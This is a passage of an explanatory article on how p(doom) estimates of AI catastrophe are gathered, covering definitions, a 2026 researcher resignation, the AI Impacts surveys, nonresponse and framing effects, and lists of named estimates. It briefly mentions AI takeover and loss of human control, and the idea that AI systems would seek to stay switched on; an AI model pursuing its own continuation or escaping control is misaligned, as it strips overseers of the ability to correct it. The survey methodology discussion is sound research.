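# Collecting p(doom) estimates from AI researchers and executives, and handling refusals and non-numeric answers

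## What a p(doom) figure is and what kinds of reply people give

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(x) stands for the probability of an event x, and people in the field use it in ordinary speech, as in "my p(doom) is 20%". AI researchers, company founders, philosophers and journalists have given such figures. Survey teams and list-makers collect them and often summarize them as a single value, usually the median.

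A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. The figure can't be a frequency, like the failure rate of a jet engine, because nobody can count how often civilisations survived building advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, estimates 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) puts that remark right beside his estimate. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (getting AI systems to act as people intend), published a set of estimates in 2023 and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He added that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything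 in between. So a gap between two people's estimates means a good deal if they are 1% and 90%, but probably very little if they are 15% and 20%.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about the end of the world in general. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. Few people outside that community and AI research used the term until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public.

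### What a bare percentage leaves open

People use "doom" to mean different events. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The essay *Disambiguating Doom* separates the death of billions, the death of everyone, and "existential disaster", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also covers a future in which humans survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. An existential disaster could therefore happen without anyone dying, and the death of billions would not be one if the survivors recovered.

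Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much one person's p(doom) can depend on the definition of doom. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave another 9% to most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and a further 15% to humanity wrecking its prospects by some other route, such as a permanent dystopia. Together, these make a 46% chance of an irreversibly bad future within ten years of building powerful AI. But he thought most humans would die in only about half of the takeovers (11%), so his estimate for most humans dying within those ten years was 11% plus 9%, or 20%. He could honestly have given either 20% or 46% as his p(doom).

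Two people who agree about the risks can also give very different figures. A commenter on King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, imagined Alice and Bob, who both think humans will very likely lose power to AI and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. Alice then concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power is unlikely, when he would put it at 95%.

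P(doom) figures also differ in the time span they cover. King's list of possible meanings includes the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever". If the risk were a steady 10% per decade, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A 10% risk over a century, by contrast, is only about 1% per decade. But few people in this debate believe the risk is steady. Many expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems, which makes their short-term and long-term figures closer together. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave 12% for doom overall in 2025 and at least 9% for extinction by 2050.

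Finally, an estimate may be conditional, meaning that it assumes something, such as that someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives this century, and sees no danger from lesser AI. The unconditional estimate for the century is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so a reporter who quotes the 40% without its condition doubles the researcher's estimate. Assumptions about human effort can matter even more. Christiano gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and roughly 50% for the same event if nobody made any effort to avoid it.

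King notes that people also blur the estimate their own analysis suggests with the one they reach after allowing for everyone else's views. Hinton has given both, above 50% on his own impression and 10% to 20% all things considered. King concludes that people should drop the term and name the exact event they mean. He also speculates, based on long arguments on Twitter and without measurements, that some people now give a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group that worries about AI. If he is right, some of the figures a compiler collects will reflect group loyalty rather than a forecast.

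### The September 2026 episode

Most of the public first heard of the idea when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

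That sentence contains no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one in a reply posted within an hour and a half, judging by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that nobody had asked Hubinger for a figure.

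Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in May 2024, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg warns against taking the size of the audience as evidence. People find a claim more plausible when they keep meeting it, whether or not it is true. Hinton had also said much the same as Coxon in 2023, to far less effect.

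Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a decent reply on his own behalf, but it does not apply to colleagues who stayed.

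Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. If both are right, public statements understate what insiders believe. But these are two people's impressions of their colleagues, and the staff who joined in publicly that week were self-selected. Zeteo's page gathers nine people who raised the alarm, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed and said nothing publicly.

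Hubinger's p(doom) figure was unusually well specified: it was a minimum probability that all humans would die within ten years. News coverage lost some of this detail. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has the minimum in its headline but not the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the decade in the headline but changed the minimum to a flat 10%. Maxwell's opening paragraph then replaced the decade with "the future" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post, although the story later quotes the post in full.

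Different audiences also understood the number differently. Axios suggested that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

### Two ways of collecting figures

P(doom) figures reach the public in two ways, as individuals' estimates and as survey results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question.

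In a survey, researchers put the same written question to many people, often with a promise of anonymity. They control the description of the event and know how many people they invited, but readers cannot look up who said what. A statement list is a collection of estimates by named people that a compiler has found in interviews, posts and articles. Anyone can check an entry against its source, but each person has answered a slightly different question, and some gave an estimate without being asked. Nobody knows how many people could have been on the list but were left out.

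Hubinger's figure is numerically close to the survey's 10%, as Nolan says, but it is one person's minimum and covers only extinction within ten years. The survey's 10% is the typical answer of a large group.

### The kinds of reply

A point answer is a single number, such as the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios in 2025. A range answer has two ends, like Hinton's 10% to 20%. These labels apply to individual replies, so the same person can appear as a point in one dataset and a range in another, depending on which statement the compiler found. Scribner, for example, lists Amodei at 10% to 25%. The meaning of a range isn't obvious, because the speaker may be unsure of the number, have two definitions of doom in mind, or feel differently from week to week.

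Some replies give only a lower or upper bound. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, consistent with a private estimate of 11% or 95%.

A verbal answer gives no number. In Scribner's report, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that any guess is a wild one but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This sets an upper limit on his estimate, but readers can't turn it into a number without knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

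A refusal happens when someone is asked for a probability and declines to give one. For example, an interviewer asks for a percentage and the guest answers that any figure would be made up. If the guest then discusses the risk and says "it keeps me up at night", the compiler has to decide whether to record a refusal or a verbal answer. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI posted a similarly ambiguous response to Hubinger. He wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," and then said that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find the narrow path between all the bad outcomes. This wasn't strictly a refusal, because nobody had asked him for a probability. He gave no number for extinction and a verbal answer that sounds rather high for a bad future more broadly, but a list with one row per person has room for only one of these.

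Silence covers people who did not reply when asked, and people who were never asked and have said nothing. The Associated Press report on the resignation, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), says in the usual wording that Coxon did not respond to messages and that the two companies did not immediately respond. Huamani was seeking comment, not a percentage, but silence about p(doom) looks the same in print. A refusal at least shows that the person received the question, whereas silence may come from a full inbox, a lawyer's advice or a lack of interest, and an outsider cannot tell which.

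### Median and mean

Suppose five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the mean is 25.2%. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 13.2% but the median would still be 10%. Collected p(doom) figures tend to look like this, with many low answers and a few near the top of the scale, so the mean and median can differ a lot. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. The median better describes the typical respondent, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried minority is.

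To find a median, the compiler has to rank the answers, which is fully possible only if they are specific numbers. A refusal can't be ranked, and a bound can be ranked only against some numbers. For example, "more than 10%" is higher than 5%, but it could be on either side of 20%.

Suppose the same compiler asked seven people and two refused. Compilers usually leave out the refusers and report the median of the remaining answers, which is 10% if those answers are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The median for all seven people would be 5% if both refusers privately thought 2%, and 20% if both thought 50%, but the five published answers would be the same in either case.

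## How surveys ask for the number and who answers

The October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, is the one most worth following in detail. It is three years old, a long time in this field, but later researchers still borrow its questions and compare their results with it.

### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

AI Impacts wanted to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of those addresses failed, leaving 18,459. The survey received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses and a little under 13% of the names.

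AI Impacts chose people by publication, so its staff didn't have to decide who counts as an expert. This method gave a student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it missed executives who don't publish and researchers whose employers keep their work private. The results therefore describe published researchers and are poor evidence of what company leaders believe.

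The team tried to get answers from people with no special interest in AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and promised to anonymise the results. In a pilot, the team offered 5% of the list $50, or an equal donation to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. Most people also received an announcement beforehand and four reminders in the nine days before the survey closed.

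A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey this large. Katja Grace, who has led every round, responds to criticisms of the survey, including its response rate, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruitment, got 4%. The results can still be badly skewed if the people who answer think differently from those who don't.

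### Four questions about the worst outcome

Each participant who completed the survey was asked two questions about extinction or a similar outcome. One, about overall impact, was the same for everyone. Participants had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 answers, the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. These estimates are conditional on such machines existing.

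Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The other question came in three versions, and each participant saw just one, chosen at random. All three described the event as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in how it comes about and by when:

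- The general version was about future AI advances causing this outcome, with no time limit. It drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5%.
- The loss-of-control version was about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it. It drew 661 answers, with a median of 10%.
- The 100-year version was the general one restricted to the next 100 years. It drew 655 answers, with a median of 5%.

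The mean for the general version was 16.2%, about three times the median. The often-quoted mean of 14.4% comes from the 100-year version.

The median for losing control of AI is twice as high as the median for AI causing a catastrophe in any way, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. The inconsistency is between the two groups, since nobody saw both versions of the question. The same thing happened in the 2022 round, with much smaller groups of 149 and 162.

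The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version, possibly because respondents seem to favour round numbers. The median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%, and that share was 47% for the general version and 51% for the loss-of-control version. Two random groups of these sizes would differ by that much about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect. The 100-year limit made a bigger difference, cutting the share from 47% to 41%. Chance would produce a gap like that only about one time in eighty, but the median stayed at 5%. The difference between "5%" in one headline and "10%" in another is therefore not very meaningful, since a small change in the answers can double the median.

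(Grace and colleagues in one place describe these shares as people who gave "greater than" 10%, and elsewhere as people who gave at least 10%. It has to be at least. If 51% had gone above 10%, the median could not have been 10%.)

The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it was in 2016. Some of the change could come from inviting a wider pool of researchers in 2023, since the 2022 survey invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered very much like everyone else.

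An earlier survey got a lower figure. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

It also isn't clear what respondents were picturing. AI Impacts included disempowerment to capture futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. Grace concedes that this leaves the share for literal extinction unknown, and she suspects it is low. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about things other than extinction. A news story that reports the 5% as the "risk of extinction" therefore leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

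### Never shown, skipped, or not a number

The survey software showed the 100-year version to only about a quarter of the 2,778 participants, and 655 answered it. Readers often assume that the other 2,100 or more refused to answer, a mistake AI Impacts spends some time correcting. Most questions in the survey went to between 5% and 50% of participants, which let the team ask about more topics without making anyone's questionnaire longer.

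The survey software chose at random who saw the 100-year version, so the quarter who saw it should resemble the other three quarters. Asking fewer people only makes the result less precise. With 655 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But people who choose to skip a question may do so for reasons related to the answer they would have given, and a larger sample doesn't correct any bias this causes.

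On average, 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it. The most-skipped question, about how many years it will take before AI can do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end.

Grace also tried a pessimistic calculation, which assumed that the 5% of participants who left early were the least worried about AI, and that another 5%, again the least worried, skipped the extinction question. If their answers were included, the true median would fall at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers for the overall-impact question and the 45th for the three extinction versions combined. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%. This rules out the idea that unworried people raised the median by abandoning the survey.

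Invalid answers were rarer still. The team excluded two answers to the extinction questions, both below 0 or above 100. Out of 17,793 sets of answers to the timing questions, it excluded as errors 21 that had no numerical probability and 95 that had no numerical year. It also corrected answers whose meaning seemed obvious, for example by deleting a typed "%" or converting "2033" to ten years from the survey date.

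"Never" was harder to handle because it is a real opinion but not a number. In 2022 the team recorded it as the highest number of years that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 as 100,000,000 years. Either choice puts these answers at the far end of the ranking, so the median is the same, but a simple mean would be very different.

A respondent who typed "nobody can know this" in a box meant for a year would have been dropped from the data, just like someone who mistyped. There were too few such answers to affect the totals, but dropping them means the survey has almost no information about people who reject the idea of putting a number on the future. Most of them presumably typed a number anyway or never took part.

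### The people who stayed away

The remaining 15,681 people with working addresses gave no answers. A common suspicion is that researchers who worry about AI were more eager to respond. Grace thinks this is probably true of AI safety specialists, a few of whom wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received invitations. This matters only if there were enough of them to shift the median.

Her best evidence comes from a question about how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone, so removing the enthusiasts doesn't change the median. This is a good check, but even the uninterested respondents had agreed to take the survey,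 and a researcher who finds talk of extinction foolish may have thought about it a great deal.

The team also looked up demographics for many people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who did their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. If that group had responded in full, the overall figures might have been slightly higher.

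Another possibility is that people recognised the organisers and guessed the subject. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with various logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% with each logo. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

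The best-known critic is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was on the list of about 20,000 researchers, but declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

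The AI Impacts survey partly answers the complaint about promotion. Half of the participants answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. But everyone then saw a list of five outcomes with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as a separate item, which invites people to assign it some probability. The data can't show how many would have thought of extinction without that prompt.

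Dietterich's refusal is also a problem because he stayed away for a reason connected with his opinion. If many others did the same, the survey overstates concern. Grace accepts that this happens but argues that it is uncommon. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, so roughly 97% of those who didn't respond had never opened it. Most nonrespondents therefore can't have been reacting to the questions in this round, although some may have remembered earlier rounds, as Dietterich did.

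She also mentions a 2024 poll in which people who declined could say why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands replied, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. From this she suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely and says the effect would be small even then.

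The published figures allow a check of that last claim. Suppose that 10% of the 15,681 non-respondents were principled refusers who privately put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and that everyone else on the list thought like the respondents. The refusers would be 8.5% of the whole population. Among respondents, 58% put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, so the share for the whole population would be 0.915 × 58%, or about 53%. The median would therefore still be at least 5%, as Grace claims. It would drop below 5% if about one in six non-respondents were refusers of this kind. That is the same proportion as in the poll, though a poll of twelve people is too small to settle the question. Assuming that every refuser would say zero is harsh, but the calculation also assumes that the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, which nobody has measured.

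Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so the team has had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying participants to reduce bias.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but as of January 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no post newer than that remark. In March 2026 the creator of a prediction market on the results extended its deadline to wait for them. For now, the 2023 round is the latest with published figures, and its participants answered before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

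### How far wording can move an estimate

The three extinction questions gave similar results, but elsewhere in the same survey the answers depended on how the question was framed. When the team asked a random half of respondents in what year high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it asked the other half for the probability of the same event by certain fixed dates, the answers implied 34 years.

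An even larger gap appeared between answers about two descriptions of nearly the same event. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this, though they note that the occupations question followed several about particular jobs. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the 69-year gap to illustrate how heavily expert surveys depend on framing.

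The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues, who organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two formats. In one, people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives the factor as 750,000. Dividing 5% by 750,000 gives about 1 in 15 million.

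If AI researchers behaved like this, the 5% median would reflect how people use percentages more than what they think about AI. Grace doubts that they do. Someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny fraction. People who had thought longer about the subject, and so had probably come across other small risks, gave similar or slightly higher figures. Her argument about whole numbers is convincing for anyone whose real estimate is tiny, but it is weaker for people who have no estimate and pick 5% because it sounds suitably small, and there may be a fair number of them.

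The tournament shows another way to deal with missing answers. People joined it to make forecasts and argue about them, so giving a number was part of participating. This largely avoids refusals, but only by recruiting people who have already agreed to give a number.

The 88 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Among the specialists, AI experts gave 3%, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and the 15 generalists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These figures come from Grace and colleagues, who include the margins of error. The 95% interval for the AI experts runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so their 3% is a rough number. It also isn't directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because the general version of that question has no deadline and includes disempowerment.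 The superforecasters and AI experts did estimate the same event by the same date, and the AI experts' figure was about eight times as high.

Another survey design asks for a separate estimate under each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, first assuming slow progress in AI and then rapid progress. Their estimates were about five times higher under rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed 10% of the population.

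To combine these answers into one p(doom), someone has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Suppose the only two scenarios are slow progress, with a 1% risk, and rapid progress, with a 5% risk. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall risk of 1.8%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance has 4.2%. These two people agree on the risk in each scenario, but their overall figures differ by more than a factor of two.

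### Surveys without a number

Some surveys don't ask for a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) instead asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage about AI, and rate the statements again. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey.

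Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% who keeps hearing 50% from colleagues might reasonably do so. This overlap shows how hard it would be to infer a probability from answers on an agreement scale.

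Field mainly studies why experts disagree. He finds two clusters of belief: experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other see it as an agent that may escape control. Participants in the tool cluster tended to know less about the safety literature. Among all participants, 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

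The evidence that a lack of information mainly explains participants' views is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. And when Field gave participants something to read, their views hardly changed, which also counts against this explanation.

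Recruitment also affects Field's results. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship programme where he did the study. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The overall average therefore depends on how many people from each group he reached. He reports the groups separately and warns that people interested in safety may have been more willing to respond.

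O'Donovan and colleagues moved further away from the forecasting format, arguing that surveys built around predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in research. They included an open text question about what worried each researcher most. Their survey had roughly 4,250 respondents, about 53% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts notes that it had a lower response rate and that the team seems to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers to differ sharply from the public, but found that the two groups agreed surprisingly often about which risks matter.

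An open question shows what is on people's minds, but not how probable they think it is. A researcher who puts 5% on extinction and 70% on a flood of fake news will reasonably write about fake news, and readers won't learn about the 5%. The AI Impacts data show the same pattern. The survey's median estimate for extinction was 5%, but when 1,345 participants rated eleven possible problems, false information such as deepfakes came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. If few people mention extinction without being prompted, that is consistent with the 5% median, but it is evidence against the idea that the typical AI researcher is preoccupied with extinction.

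On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those questioned in the most recent survey of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a view about policy, and a respondent's p(doom) can't be inferred from it. One person might want a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or because of job losses, while another might accept a 20% risk because they expect a less careful rival to go ahead anyway.

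### When the sample selects itself

The highest medians come from groups in which nearly everyone already cares about the subject. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented. The median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical researcher's answer in the AI Impacts survey.

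That 25% is hard to use for three reasons. The organisers reported how many people agreed to publication but not how many answered and withheld consent, so nobody outside can work out what share of the responses is missing. They acknowledged the missing responses as an extra source of bias. The question also didn't mention AI. One participant said their estimate came mostly from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, which many people wouldn't count towards p(doom). Participants also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

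Readers also objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook, given them essays by leading figures who held it, and then presented their answers as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the essays. The invitations matter more than the essays for the 25% figure, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous rarely choose careers in AI safety.

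Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed safety researchers in 2021 and received 44 replies. Their estimates were higher than those in other surveys of much the same community. Discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* raised several possible reasons. People with high estimates may have been more likely to reply. Those who had followed a forum debate about the risk may have anchored on the figures in it. Respondents also knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, which might have nudged them towards an answer he would approve of. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague to avoid these effects.

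The clearest comparison with AI researchers comes from a non-expert audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a nearly identical version of the general extinction question from AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, with the median answer in the 40% to 60% bracket. The AI researchers' median on the original question was 5%, so the median was about ten times higher among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

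Self-selection probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it. The Harvard version included a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, which may have led people to imagine a world without safety measures. Its respondents picked a bracket instead of typing a number. More than two years of rapid progress also separated the two surveys, and the audience were members of the public, who may see the risk differently from researchers whether or not they attend such events. Putting the same question to a random sample of Harvard students would separate some of these causes.

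The table lists the main surveys. Their medians refer to different events and dates, as described above. A dash means the number isn't available.

| Survey and question | Invited | Took part | Shown the question | Gave a usable number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: extremely bad outcome | 2,652 | 524 | – | – | 2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022: general | about 4,270 | 738 | random subset | 149 | 5% |
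| Grace and colleagues, 2022: loss of control | about 4,270 | 738 | random subset | 162 | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: overall impact | 20,066 | 2,778 | everyone | 2,704 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: general | 20,066 | 2,778 | about half | 1,321 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: loss of control | 20,066 | 2,778 | about a quarter | 661 | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: within 100 years | 20,066 | 2,778 | about a quarter | 655 | 5% |
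| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | – | 88 | everyone | expected of everyone | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: existential risk generalists | – | 15 | everyone | expected of everyone | 4.75% |
| Field, 2025: agreement scales | 1,090 | 111 | no such question | none | none |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | – | 59 published | everyone | 59 | 25% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | public audience | – | everyone who took part | brackets only | 40–60% bracket |

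## How lists of named people's estimates are built

Statement lists grow one quotation at a time, and Hubinger's row in Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values is a typical example. CNBC covered his September post the day after he published it. A volunteer editor then added his "more than 10%" to the table, citing the CNBC story and noting the ten-year limit in a footnote. Nobody had to contact Hubinger. The row will stay until another editor replaces it with a newer statement or deletes it.

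An estimate in the table changes only if the person gives a new one in public and an editor notices, which can take years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is listed at more than 80% as of December 2023, with a footnote that his estimate had been about 20% two years earlier. Someone whose estimate quadrupled in two years could easily have changed his mind again in the next three.

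### Lists made for different purposes

Michael Aird built an early list in 2020 for the research group Convergence Analysis. He had noticed that people kept citing one informal 2008 survey of catastrophe researchers, and he expected them to rely as heavily on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a new book by the philosopher Toby Ord. People who have seen only one estimate tend to stay close to it, so Aird collected every estimate he could find, hoping that a wide range would reduce the influence of any single one. He also offered readers a blank copy of the spreadsheet so they could write down their own numbers before looking at anyone else's.

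Aird's database covers all existential risks, not just AI, and includes only estimates of how likely an extreme outcome is. When a reader suggested a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, he left it out because it wasn't a probability of catastrophe. He warned that people who publish such estimates usually already worry about the subject. But a list doesn't always give higher figures than a survey. Commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Aird found that the 44 safety researchers Bensinger surveyed gave notably higher estimates than several in his database, including Ord's.

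AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database but covers only AI and only people who work on AI safety. It has 25 estimates from 15 people. Its most useful column describes what each person was estimating. Adam Gleave, for example, has three rows from 2019 for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60% to 70% without any work by the safety community, 30% to 40% with a middling amount, and 10% to 20% with the best efforts. A list with one row per person would have room for only one of these estimates.

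Jeffrey Heninger, the page's main author, also explains how some people reached their figures. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each assuming the ones before it:

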